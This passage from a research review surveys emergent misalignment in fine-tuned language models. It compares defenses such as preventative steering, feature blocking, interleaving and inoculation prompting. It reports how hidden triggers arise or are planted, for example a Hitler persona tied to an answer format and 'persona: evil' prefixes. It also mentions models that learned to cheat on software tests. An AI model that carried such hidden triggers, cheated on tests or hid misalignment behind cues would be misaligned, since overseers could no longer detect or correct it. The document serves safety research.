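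The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, and misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50. But the overall misalignment rate was only about 2%, most of the effect came from two questions, and some misalignment remained at the highest ranks. Li and colleagues' 12 models are stronger evidence that a low rank isn't necessary, because all of them were fully fine-tuned. A low rank may encourage a single offset, but broad misalignment also occurs with full fine-tuning.

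### Which form fits best

A constant offset is enough to make a model misaligned, but it poorly describes what fine-tuning does. Models trained on insecure code become less harmful on prompts less like their training data, and a constant offset cannot easily explain this in cases where the prompts' open-endedness does not account for the difference. The near-constant gate in Gemma may be an exception if later layers amplify small differences.

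A single gated offset best fits the models trained on advice. Their directions largely agree, a rank-one adapter can reproduce the behavior, and the same few attention heads contribute in all three datasets. The gate probably depends on how similar an input is to the training inputs, with some training examples counting more than others and the later layers adding a threshold.

No single direction fits all the datasets. Several gated offsets built from a limited number of existing features fit better. Many fine-tunes share the toxic persona feature, while other features depend on the format and subject of the data. Each fine-tuned model could still add only one direction. To test this, researchers would need to compare the true offsets of an insecure-code model on many different prompts. The direction would differ only between datasets if these offsets all pointed the same way, but if it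 changed with the prompt, describing even one narrow fine-tune would require several offsets or rerouting.

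## Adding or blocking the direction during training

Comparing finished models shows which directions fine-tuning added, but not whether learning the behavior required them. Researchers can test this by adding or blocking a direction during training. If a model learns a behavior as an offset, adding that offset during training should make learning it unnecessary. Blocking the offset should either prevent the model from learning the behavior or make it learn the behavior another way.

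A simple sum makes the first prediction more precise. Suppose a model fits its training data best when one layer's activations move by sv, where v is a fixed direction and s is a number. If researchers add εv during training, the weights have to learn only the remaining (s − ε)v, and this is what the model keeps when the researchers take the added vector away:

- If ε is between 0 and s, the model keeps a weaker version of the behavior.
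- If ε equals s, it learns nothing along v.
- If ε is larger than s, it ends up pushed away from the behavior.
- If ε is negative, it learns a stronger version.

If fitting the data requires a gated offset g(x)v and a constant vector εv is added during training, the weights have to learn the remainder, (g(x) − ε)v. The constant vector can supply the average offset, but the weights still have to learn how the offset varies between inputs.

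### Preventative steering

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed adding the unwanted direction during training in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and called the method preventative steering. A persona vector is a mean-difference vector for a character trait, such as being evil or sycophantic. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how to build one:

1. Have a language model answer questions that tend to bring out the trait, once with a prompt that asks for the trait and once with a prompt that asks for its opposite.
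2. Use a second model as a judge, and keep only the answers that show the intended character.
3. Run the model that is to be fine-tuned on both sets of answers, and compute the mean-difference vector over the answer tokens at each layer.

Grant and colleagues added the "evil" vector to every token at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while they trained a LoRA on malicious answers, and removed the vector afterwards. An AI judge scored the model's answers for evil from 0 to 100. The average score was 91.7 after training without the vector, 63.3 with it at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. With milder training data, strength 2 reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3.

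The protection depended on the direction. When scaled to the same length, a random vector left 98% of the trait and a sycophancy vector left 95%. The protection also depended on the trait. A hallucination vector reduced the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

To measure the side effects of steering, Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still learn. Without steering, the model wrote 99.4% of its text on new questions in capitals. Steering at strength 2 reduced this to 50.8%, and higher strengths blocked the habit. An offset for evil should not affect capital letters, so a strong vector apparently interferes with learning more generally. Some of what the model learns with the vector added may work only while the vector is present.

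### Where the simple account fails

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a general argument for the method. They model training as adding a term to an answer's log-probability for each concept that the data reward. If steering already supplies the term for an unwanted concept, training doesn't need to change the weights to produce it, which they call "explaining away" the concept. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, they planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training data. Steering towards a trait during training substantially reduced how often the model later showed it, though the size of the reduction varied by trait.

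Grant and colleagues measured the training pressure towards the evil trait, which adding the evil vector is supposed to remove. Before training, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the activations had an average cosine of 0.012 with the vector, so the data pushed towards the trait. Adding the vector at strength 2 changed the average to −0.021, so the data pushed away from the trait. These cosines are small, but the average cosine with a random direction was close to zero.

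By the chain rule,

dL/dε = Σₜ(∇ₜL · v)

where L is the loss and ∇ₜL is its gradient with respect to the activation at token t. The loss is therefore lowest at the strength where the total push along v is zero, which was about 0.75. According to the simple account, a model trained near this strength should learn almost none of the trait. At strength 1, however, the model still scored 63.3. Protection kept improving at higher strengths, although the vector then made the training data harder to predict.

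The model's activations after training are even harder to reconcile with a single offset. At strength 2, they overshot, as the simple account predicts. Once the vector was removed, their average component along v was smaller than in the original model. But this model still scored 33.3 for evil. The remaining evil must come from other directions, or from prompts on which the component along v is above average.

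In another experiment, Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along v at every layer instead of adding a vector. After one epoch (one pass through the data), the evil score was 89.6, compared with 90.0 in normal training. The model could therefore learn the trait from gradients in other directions, although the resulting updates may still have increased the component along v as a side effect.

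The direction does matter, though. Forcing the gradient to push away from v reduced the score to 0.5, and forcing it to push towards v produced a score of 97.7 even when the training data were harmless. These interventions are extreme, and on the malicious data, forcing the gradient towards v reduced the coherence of the answers from 89 to 31 out of 100.

### Steering away from the direction and deleting it

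The simple account also predicts that steering away from a trait during training will make it stronger afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found this effect in models trained on bad medical advice with full fine-tuning. Steering away from the misalignment direction raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B, and from about 24% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering with random vectors did not raise the rate. The result held across three training runs at each model size.

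Steering away from a direction v is a poor way to block it, because the weights can learn an opposite vector that cancels the steering. Deleting each activation's component along v works better, because it also removes anything the weights add along v at that layer.

Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf found a four-dimensional subspace in Qwen2.5-14B that represents a reckless speaker. Deleting it throughout training on harmful advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while deleting a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Deleting the reckless-speaker subspace after training removed only about a third of the misalignment. Fine-tuning apparently needed these directions to develop the behavior, but the fine-tuned model relied on them less.

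The deletion also eliminated the harmful advice the model was supposed to learn. On a scale where 1 means full adherence to the trained behavior, the score fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This is not separate evidence that the narrow and broad behaviors share a direction, because Nadaf derived both scores from the same rating of how aligned an answer was. Anything that made all answers more aligned would lower both scores.

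Blocking changes to the weights was much less effective. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the gradients of the matrices that write to the residual stream, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% in normal training, possibly because the unchanged layers can convert an offset in another direction into the blocked one. Nadaf also found that the subspace accounted for only 0.3% of the size of the weight change in a finished fine-tune, and that subtracting this part did not reduce misalignment.

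Deleting directions while training a model on insecure code can reduce emergent misalignment without destroying the trained behavior. Drake and Eberstadt describe earlier work in which Helena Casademunt and colleagues did this, then tested the model without the deletion. Emergent misalignment fell about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and sixfold in a Mistral model.

### Blocking selected features with BLOCK-EM

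Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, limit selected sparse-autoencoder features instead of deleting a whole direction. They worked mainly with layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a dictionary of about 131,000 features. To choose the features, they proceeded as follows:

1. Compare the original model with one trained on bad financial advice, using 44 test prompts, and take the 250 features that increased most and the 250 that decreased most.
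2. Steer with each feature to see whether it can make the original model misaligned and repair the misaligned one. Shortlist up to 40 features from each group.
3. For each shortlisted feature, find the strongest steering that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the 20 features with the largest effects.

They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty:

L_block = Σ₊ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² + Σ₋ max(0, zₖ⁰ − zₖ)²

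Here zₖ is the strength of feature k in the model during training, and zₖ⁰ is its strength in the original model on the same text. The first sum covers features that increase with misalignment, and the second covers those that decrease. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction. The training loss is the usual loss plus λ times the average penalty over the answer tokens.

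On new prompts, the penalty reduced the misalignment caused by training on financial advice from 40% to 21% at λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% at λ = 100,000, though 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher value. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then used the same 20 features while training on six domains, and report reductions of up to 95%. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow harmful task fell by 4% in relative terms. The models could therefore learn to give bad advice without strengthening the features that spread misalignment to other subjects.

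Penalizing 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalizing features chosen only by how much they had changed reduced it partially. Misalignment dropped sharply once the penalty covered about 13 features. The three features added just before that point had little effect by themselves, so it seems that training can use the remaining features when too few are blocked. As with the persona features in GPT-4o, these results don't rule out a single offset.

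Misalignment returned with longer training. After two epochs at λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned, even though the penalty stayed close to zero. The blocked features had not come back, so something else was producing the behavior.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu traced the return of misalignment to layer 20 or earlier. Misalignment still returned when they trained only the layers up to 20, so it did not depend on changes to later layers. Misalignment disappeared when they replaced the layer-20 activation of each generated token with the original model's. When they searched that layer again, they found other features that could cause and repair misalignment, with about 60% of the effect of the original set. Blocking an enlarged set of 100 features kept misalignment lower but did not stop it from returning.

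Longer training therefore produced misalignment through changes that the chosen features did not capture. This does not show that an ordinary fine-tune uses several offsets, because fine-tuning may normally add one vector and use a different one only when the first is penalized. The experiment shows that the original features are not necessary for misalignment, but not whether they explain it in an unrestricted fine-tune.

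### Four defenses compared

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared four main ways of protecting a model during training:

- A KL penalty keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the original model.
- A method called LDIFS keeps its activations close to the original's, by penalizing the squared distance between them at every fifth layer.
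- Preventative steering adds an evil persona vector.
- Interleaving mixes harmless conversations into the training data, in an amount equal to 5% of the harmful examples.

They also tried choosing the harmless conversations more carefully. They used examples that misaligned models predict much less accurately than an aligned model does, and left out refusals.

The misalignment experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, trained on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of misaligned answers on general questions and on the trained task, averaged over these four datasets. The other columns give accuracy after training on harmless tasks: arithmetic with redefined operators, questions in Faroese, and mathematics with reinforcement learning. The mathematics test used a 3-billion-parameter model.

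| Defense | Broad misalignment | Narrow harmful task | Redefined arithmetic | Faroese | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 | Not tested |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Interleaving, random data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
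| Interleaving, selected data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 | Not tested |

The KL penalty reduced broad misalignment but stopped the model from learning the new arithmetic, which requires answers that the original model considers very unlikely. LDIFS had almost no effect on anything, and changing the strength of its penalty a hundredfold made hardly any difference. If misalignment is an offset, keeping activations close to their original values should reduce it. However, the penalty may have been too weak to do this, so the result is only weak evidence against an offset.

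Preventative steering worked well with supervised training but failed with reinforcement learning, where accuracy ended below its starting point. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own training answers while being steered with the evil vector, so it probably produced too few good ones to learn from.

Only interleaving reduced broad misalignment while keeping both the narrow harmful task and the harmless tasks intact. A constant offset strong enough to cause harmful advice everywhere could not produce this pattern unless later layers blocked it outside the trained subject. The model therefore seems to learn from the interleaved data to limit the behavior to the trained subject, as predicted in the earlier numerical example. Some of the leak remained, also as predicted, especially in the larger model. In Qwen2.5-32B, broad misalignment fell from an average of 30.3% to 4.5% with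 selected data and to 0.6% with preventative steering. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so small differences between the methods mean little.

Kaczér and colleagues put the best reductions in misalignment during training at about 95%, compared with about 85% when Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues steered finished models with sparse-autoencoder features, but the models and datasets were different. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the methods on the same datasets and found that BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than either preventative steering or steering after training, for a similar loss of performance on the narrow task.

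### Whether the narrow task needs the same direction

The average for preventative steering conceals a large difference between code and advice. The figures give the percentage of misaligned answers on the trained task:

| Training data | 7B, no defense | 7B, steered | 32B, no defense | 32B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 51.6 | 51.3 | 56.7 | 46.3 |
| Legal advice | 22.7 | 3.9 | 31.3 | 0.9 |
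| Medical advice | 51.7 | 29.7 | 64.3 | 3.2 |
| Security advice | 16.8 | 6.2 | 25.3 | 2.1 |

When the model was fine-tuned on insecure code, steering almost eliminated broad misalignment but left most of the narrow behavior. The model apparently learned to write flawed code separately from the evil persona, which would require at least two offsets or some other computation. When the model was fine-tuned on harmful advice, steering suppressed both the broad misalignment and the narrow behavior, as it would if they used the same offset.

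But BLOCK-EM removed most of the broad misalignment while retaining harmful advice, so the two can be separated for advice as well. Preventative steering may have suppressed the advice because the vector Kaczér and colleagues used was too strong. The weights may have learned to push away from the evil direction, which would make harmful advice less likely even if it had its own offset. In Grant and colleagues' experiment, a moderate strength already caused this kind of overshoot.

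Drake and Eberstadt found that the type of fine-tuning also affects whether a model uses the direction. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with a LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. The share of the weight change along the misalignment direction was 3.7 times the chance level for the LoRA and 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. This difference did not appear with an independently built persona vector, so the measurement depends on how the researchers define the direction.

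Their explanation, which resembles FAR.AI's, is that the direction is a shortcut for a fine-tune with limited capacity. Broad misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64 in a single series of runs, but FAR.AI found that it peaked at an intermediate rank, so the relationship between rank and misalignment is uncertain.

Training on bad medical advice, however, caused misalignment in 25.1% of answers with a LoRA and 22.1% with full fine-tuning, so extra capacity alone did not keep that behavior narrow.

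## Misalignment that appears only in contexts resembling the training data

Mixing harmless conversations into the training data suppressed broad misalignment without disturbing the narrow task, which made it look like the best of the four defenses. But broad misalignment was measured with questions that did not resemble the harmful examples. If fine-tuning learns a gated offset, the harmless data may turn the offset off for ordinary questions and leave it on for prompts that resemble the harmful data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested for this after three treatments: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and rewording the training prompts so that the bad behavior seems acceptable.

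### Poisonous fish recipes

In the first experiment, the harmful and benign examples had the same form. The researchers generated recipes for 3,000 fish or seafood dishes, each with a dangerous ingredient such as oleander leaves, and safe recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

The test used the eight questions from the original study of emergent misalignment and a maritime version of each. After training on data with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user was planning a seafood dinner with historical figures. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions,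 did not fall.

These rates are low, and with 100 answers per question, the smallest may reflect only one or two answers. The separation was also less clean in GPT-4.1. Detailed results from Dubiński and colleagues show that it gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even at 10% poisonous recipes, although their summary says these questions produced none at any mixture. The spillover grew with the share of poisonous recipes.

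### Insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations

The second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations, whose answers came from GPT-4.1. The researchers asked the eight questions with and without a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. The figures give the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Ordinary format | Python-string format |
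|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |

GPT-4o fine-tuned only on insecure code gave misaligned answers to about 20% of ordinary questions. Replacing a tenth of the code with conversations almost eliminated these answers, but they returned when the model was given a formatting instruction. With that instruction, some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code.

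The gate account predicts this separation. As in the earlier numerical example, the benign data reduce the offset on conversations, which the test questions resemble, but nothing in the data penalizes it on code.

With the Python format, the models still gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on subjects unrelated to programming. A model that misbehaved only by writing insecure code would have fitted the training data just as well. The benign data apparently had a much larger effect on when the offset applied than on what it did.

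Other reminders of code also triggered misalignment, including a web-application template and, less strongly, a note that the user was a Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern when trained on insecure code. When the researchers trained it on bad security advice instead, the request "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner" acted as a trigger.

A single gated offset does not so easily explain the answers to some questions. When asked what it would wish for, GPT-4o gave the most misaligned answers at an intermediate mixture and fewer when the training data contained more insecure code. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because there were six training runs at each of three mixtures. If more harmful data only strengthened one offset, the rate should not fall. It may have fallen because the researchers excluded answers consisting of code, and a model trained on more code may write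 some of its misaligned answers as code. Several offsets that grow at different rates could also produce a peak.

Dubiński and colleagues explain their results by dividing the effect of fine-tuning into an unconditional and a conditional part. In the notation used so far, that could be

h' = h + (g₀ + g₁(x))v

where g₀ is the same for every prompt and g₁(x) depends on the context. Benign data would then mainly reduce g₀. But the study measured only the models' answers. It cannot show that both parts use the same direction v, or whether the gate is in the new weights, the later layers or attention.

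### Benign training afterwards

Developers might instead try to repair a misaligned model by training it on benign data. After GPT-4o had learned to write insecure code, the researchers trained it on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations. After training on all 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the questions used the Python format, the rate was about ten times higher but still only 0.41%, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

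The remaining misalignment in GPT-4o is therefore real but very small. Misalignment also persisted in GPT-4.1 when coding cues were present, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 conversations.

The gate account can explain why mixing in benign data left so much more misalignment than training on benign data afterward. During mixed training, the harmful examples continue to strengthen the offset on code until the model has learned them, so it reaches full strength there however much the benign data reduce it elsewhere. Later benign training includes no harmful examples to restore the offset. As in the numerical example, removing the leak then also weakens the offset on code, and a threshold in later layers could turn this weakening into a much larger drop in misaligned answers.

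Benign training may work less well when it covers only some of the contexts where a model is used. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on agentic tasks.

### Inoculation prompting

The third treatment changes the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give every training example a system prompt requesting the unwanted behavior, then use the trained model without that prompt. Anthropic describes the same technique for models that learn to cheat on software tests.

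One demonstration trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, while the models still learned the narrow tasks.

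The usual explanation resembles the one for preventative steering. In the formal version by Bhalla and colleagues, the contribution of the prompt to an answer y is

A = log P(y | x, with the prompt) − log P(y | x, without it)

where P is the original model's probability and x is the user's request. Suppose the model would give a bad answer with probability 0.001, and the prompt raises this to 0.5. The loss on that answer falls from 6.9 to 0.7 before training starts, so the weights have much less to learn.

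The content of the prompt seems to matter. In the insecure code experiments, prompts that described the behavior worked, while a similar prompt that did not mention the flaws had no effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues also taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The equivalent experiment with Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

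However, a prompt rarely accounts for the whole behavior, and fine-tuning trains the rest into the weights using examples that all contain the prompt. A gate that measures similarity to those examples should open wider when the prompt is present. Inoculation can therefore stop the model from learning part of a behavior and hide another part when the prompt is absent.

Putting the inoculation prompt back after training can separate these effects. If the model had only learned less from training, it should then behave no worse than the original model given the same prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and truthful, helpful answers to everything else. Under this prompt, the original model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight general questions. After training on false answers written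 by another model, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time with the same prompt, so training had linked broad misalignment to the prompt.

Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke report in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) that training with an arbitrary fixed prompt can stop a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent, even if the prompt does not describe the trait. Rewording the prompt across training examples weakens this effect and lets wanted traits generalize again. It also brings back some of the unwanted trait, as one would expect if the fixed wording had been acting as a gate.

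Inoculation also appears to reduce what a model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation lowered emergent misalignment in three models with 6.9 billion parameters from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Prompts that asked for the trait reduced it more than placebo prompts did, and some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. If inoculation only put the misalignment behind a gate that the prompt fully opened, no protection would have remained in that test. Inoculation seems to both reduce learning and gate what is learned, in proportions that vary between experiments.

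### Similar and opposite prompts as triggers

A gate based on similarity should respond to more than the exact training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The models gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model and models trained on secure code did not. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues had already found that "You write secure code" could trigger misalignment in their inoculated models.

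The most striking results involve a planted Hitler persona. The training data combined 90 answers consistent with Hitler's biography with 3,000 benign examples. The 90 questions all asked for a distinctive answer format, which became a trigger for the persona. The researchers added the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and trained ten models. When asked for their names in the trigger format, the models identified as Hitler at these rates:

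| System prompt during the test | Trained without inoculation | Trained with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | At most 1% in seven of ten models |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | From 0% to 90%, depending on the model |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | Nearly 100% |

The inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in models trained without the prompt but almost always produced the persona in models trained with it, so the prompt's ordinary meaning cannot explain why it triggers the persona. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the persona. A gate that measures similarity can respond in much the same way to an instruction and its negation, since they share most of their words.

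The inoculated models behaved normally when the question did not ask for the special format, so they needed two cues to act misaligned. A linear gate followed by a threshold could produce this if each cue contributed to the gate but neither alone was enough to cross the threshold.

The account does not predict how wide a range of prompts will trigger the behavior. A second inoculation prompt asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given. The persona returned 90% of the time with that prompt, and often with paraphrases of it, but not when the researchers deleted just "well-known" or just "20th-century". Anyone checking an inoculated model would have to guess which changes to the prompt matter.

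A justification in the user's message can also become a trigger for misalignment. In the original study, training on insecure code caused little misalignment when users requested the code for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 models on those requests, and the models gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of general questions placed in a similar classroom setting, even though the new prompt said the answer would contain no intentional errors. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

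*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests the cue by using an invented token in the inoculation prompts. Every tested system prompt containing the token increased misalignment. Prompts that negated the instruction, or replaced the token with English synonyms, often did too. The size of the effect varied widely between training runs, but the gate seemed to depend more on the token than on its meaning in context.

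### On-policy data and reasoning traces

If the weights learn only what the prompt leaves unexplained, training answers that the model already finds likely should produce a weaker gate. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with on-policy data, meaning answers that the model itself had written under the inoculation prompt. Off-policy answers came from another model. The figures give the percentage of misaligned answers when the training prompt, or a similar justification, was present during the test:

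| Model and training data | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, false trivia answers | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia answers | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia answers, stricter filter | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false trivia answers, longer prompt | 18.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia answers, longer prompt | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0 | 0.0 |
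| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice for teaching | 3.3 | 1.3 |

On-policy data helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek considerably but often made little difference to Qwen. The researchers' filtering may partly explain this. They discarded answers with arbitrary features, such as containing a word that starts with "a", so that the models wouldn't merely relearn their own answers. As a result, even the on-policy data differed from what the model would normally write.

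A more direct experiment ranked false answers from five models by how unlikely the model being trained was to produce them. With inoculation, misalignment in DeepSeek rose from 0.2% for the most likely answers to 8.7% at the fourth of five levels of unlikelihood, then fell slightly to 7.4% at the fifth. In Qwen, it rose from 2.7% to 15.8% over the same four levels. DeepSeek models trained without inoculation had high rates at every level. The gate account predicts both the rise with inoculation and the high rates without it.

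Reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem before answering, may also help to explain the bad behavior. For example, the model might write that the user wants a wrong answer. The researchers trained DeepSeek on false answers from Qwen, with and without Qwen's reasoning traces. Under the inoculation prompt, 3.1% of answers were misaligned when the training data included the traces, and 6.3% when it did not.

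The paper also compares these rates with the 18.4% in the table, but that figure comes from answers of at most eight words, while the new answers had at least 20. Answer length may account for some of the difference, so the comparison between 3.1% and 6.3% is more reliable. Reasoning traces did not help Qwen, which gave misaligned answers 17.0% of the time.

### Inoculating with an adapter instead of a prompt

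Another way to test the gate account is to supply the unwanted trait without putting a cue in the text. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, do this in three steps:

1. Train a LoRA on examples of the unwanted trait alone.
2. Attach it, freeze it, and train a second LoRA on the data for the actual task, which also show the unwanted trait.
3. Remove the first LoRA and keep the second.

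If the behavior becomes linked to the first LoRA, removing that LoRA also removes the cue. In three experiments where inoculation prompts had created unexpected triggers, the researchers tried system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, reused its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. They found no new triggers in models trained with the plain adapter. An automated search for harmful prompts also found no triggers, though that is weak evidence because a trigger may be hard to guess.

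The researchers also tried two versions with trained gates. In one, the gates adjusted the strength of the frozen LoRA at each token, and weak triggers appeared in one of the three experiments. In the other, the gates adjusted both LoRAs in opposite directions, and clear triggers appeared in two. All of these triggers were weaker than those from inoculation prompts. The offset account roughly predicts this. Where a gate reduces the supplied trait, the task LoRA has to provide more of it, so it can learn an input-dependent offset that remains after the gates are removed.

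The plain adapter also preserved less of the behavior the researchers wanted to keep. Results across nine experiments were too uncertain to determine how much better the adapters were overall than the best alternatives.

### Cues from the chat template

Chat models receive each conversation in a template, which marks where messages begin and may add a default system prompt. Developers can therefore include a cue in the training data without noticing.

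An independent researcher found context-dependent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training a LoRA, as a control, on 10,000 of the benign conversations from Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. The model's template adds "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" if the user supplies no system prompt. In each of three training runs, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time with that sentence and 1% to 2% without it, averaged over 26 questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers in either case.

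The effect is small, and the evidence for it is fairly weak. Almost all of it came from 18 advice questions written for the project, while the eight standard questions showed almost no difference. The string also made more answers incoherent, and including those answers reduced the gap in the first run from 2.9 to 1.7 percentage points. The misalignment may come from earlier conversation turns, some of which contain poor answers from older models.

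Still, every training example contained the string, so the model had no examples without it from which to learn a distinction. Similarity to the training inputs is enough to produce this kind of gate. But the markers that open a message also appear in every later conversation, so an offset that responded only to them would produce the behavior everywhere.

### Aligned data in the wrong context

Similarity can also open a gate where training never intended it to. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on answers that were appropriate in their original setting. One dataset recommended choosing animals by sex for breeding, another recommended keeping and sharing research data, and a third described dangerous acts by animals or soldiers. The tests asked similarly structured questions about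 people at work, app users' personal data and human safety. The figures give the range of misaligned answers across the four models:

| Test subject | Before training | After training on the related dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The misalignment stayed fairly narrow. Training on one subject had much less effect on other subjects, and no model gave more than 2% misaligned answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment. In the privacy experiment, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce misalignment, but 50 good answers about user privacy returned it to its original level, as expected from the numerical example.

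Bakman and colleagues then looked for the cause in the models' activations. At the last token of a question, the training and test questions had very similar activations before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. Unrelated questions were less similar on both measures. We would expect this result when the same weight change multiplies similar inputs.

The researchers also averaged the shift over the training questions, which gave a single offset at each layer, and added these offsets to the original model's activations on the test questions. The offsets were learned entirely from acceptable answers, but they caused much more misalignment in this different context than a random vector did.

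Finally, they made the two contexts less similar during training by subtracting a multiple of the average test-question activation from every token of the training questions. Misalignment fell substantially in most cases. The models still learned the training answers, but less well, with an average loss of 1.32 compared with 0.94 in normal training. This supports a causal role for similarity. However, the subtraction was applied only during training, so the misaligned behavior may have become tied to its presence, as it can with an arbitrary fixed prompt. Subtracting a random vector of the same size would help separate these explanations.

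The misalignment directions for the three subjects were nearly perpendicular. They are mean-difference vectors, so they may partly represent subject matter, but they show no sign of a common "evil" offset. Each dataset seems to teach its own behavior, which becomes harmful when the gate activates it on the wrong inputs.

### A persona vector with and without a trigger

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, come closer to measuring a gate's value. They propose that fine-tuning teaches a model a lasting character, which a prompt can activate. To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on 500 malicious answers to questions that began with a trigger, such as "persona: evil", and 500 good answers to the same questions without the trigger. The models expressed the evil trait strongly with the trigger and hardly at all without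 it.

The researchers measured how far the Qwen model's activations pointed along a vector for evil during each answer. The values stayed near their original level without the trigger and rose sharply with it, and answers with higher values tended to be more malicious. A gated offset along that vector would produce this pattern.

The trait could also appear without a trigger. Su and colleagues trained models on evil answers with no trigger, then embedded harmful requests in text that matched the evil character. The fine-tuned models complied with 76% to 81% of the requests, compared with at most 1% for the original models. Successful requests raised the activations along the evil vector, while direct harmful requests that failed did not.

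Su and colleagues call this evidence correlational. It also has a weakness as a measurement of a gate, because they took the activations from the answers, and a malicious answer may activate a representation of evil in any model that reads it. Measuring the true offset at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, would avoid this problem.

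## Planted triggers: sleeper agents and language-switching models

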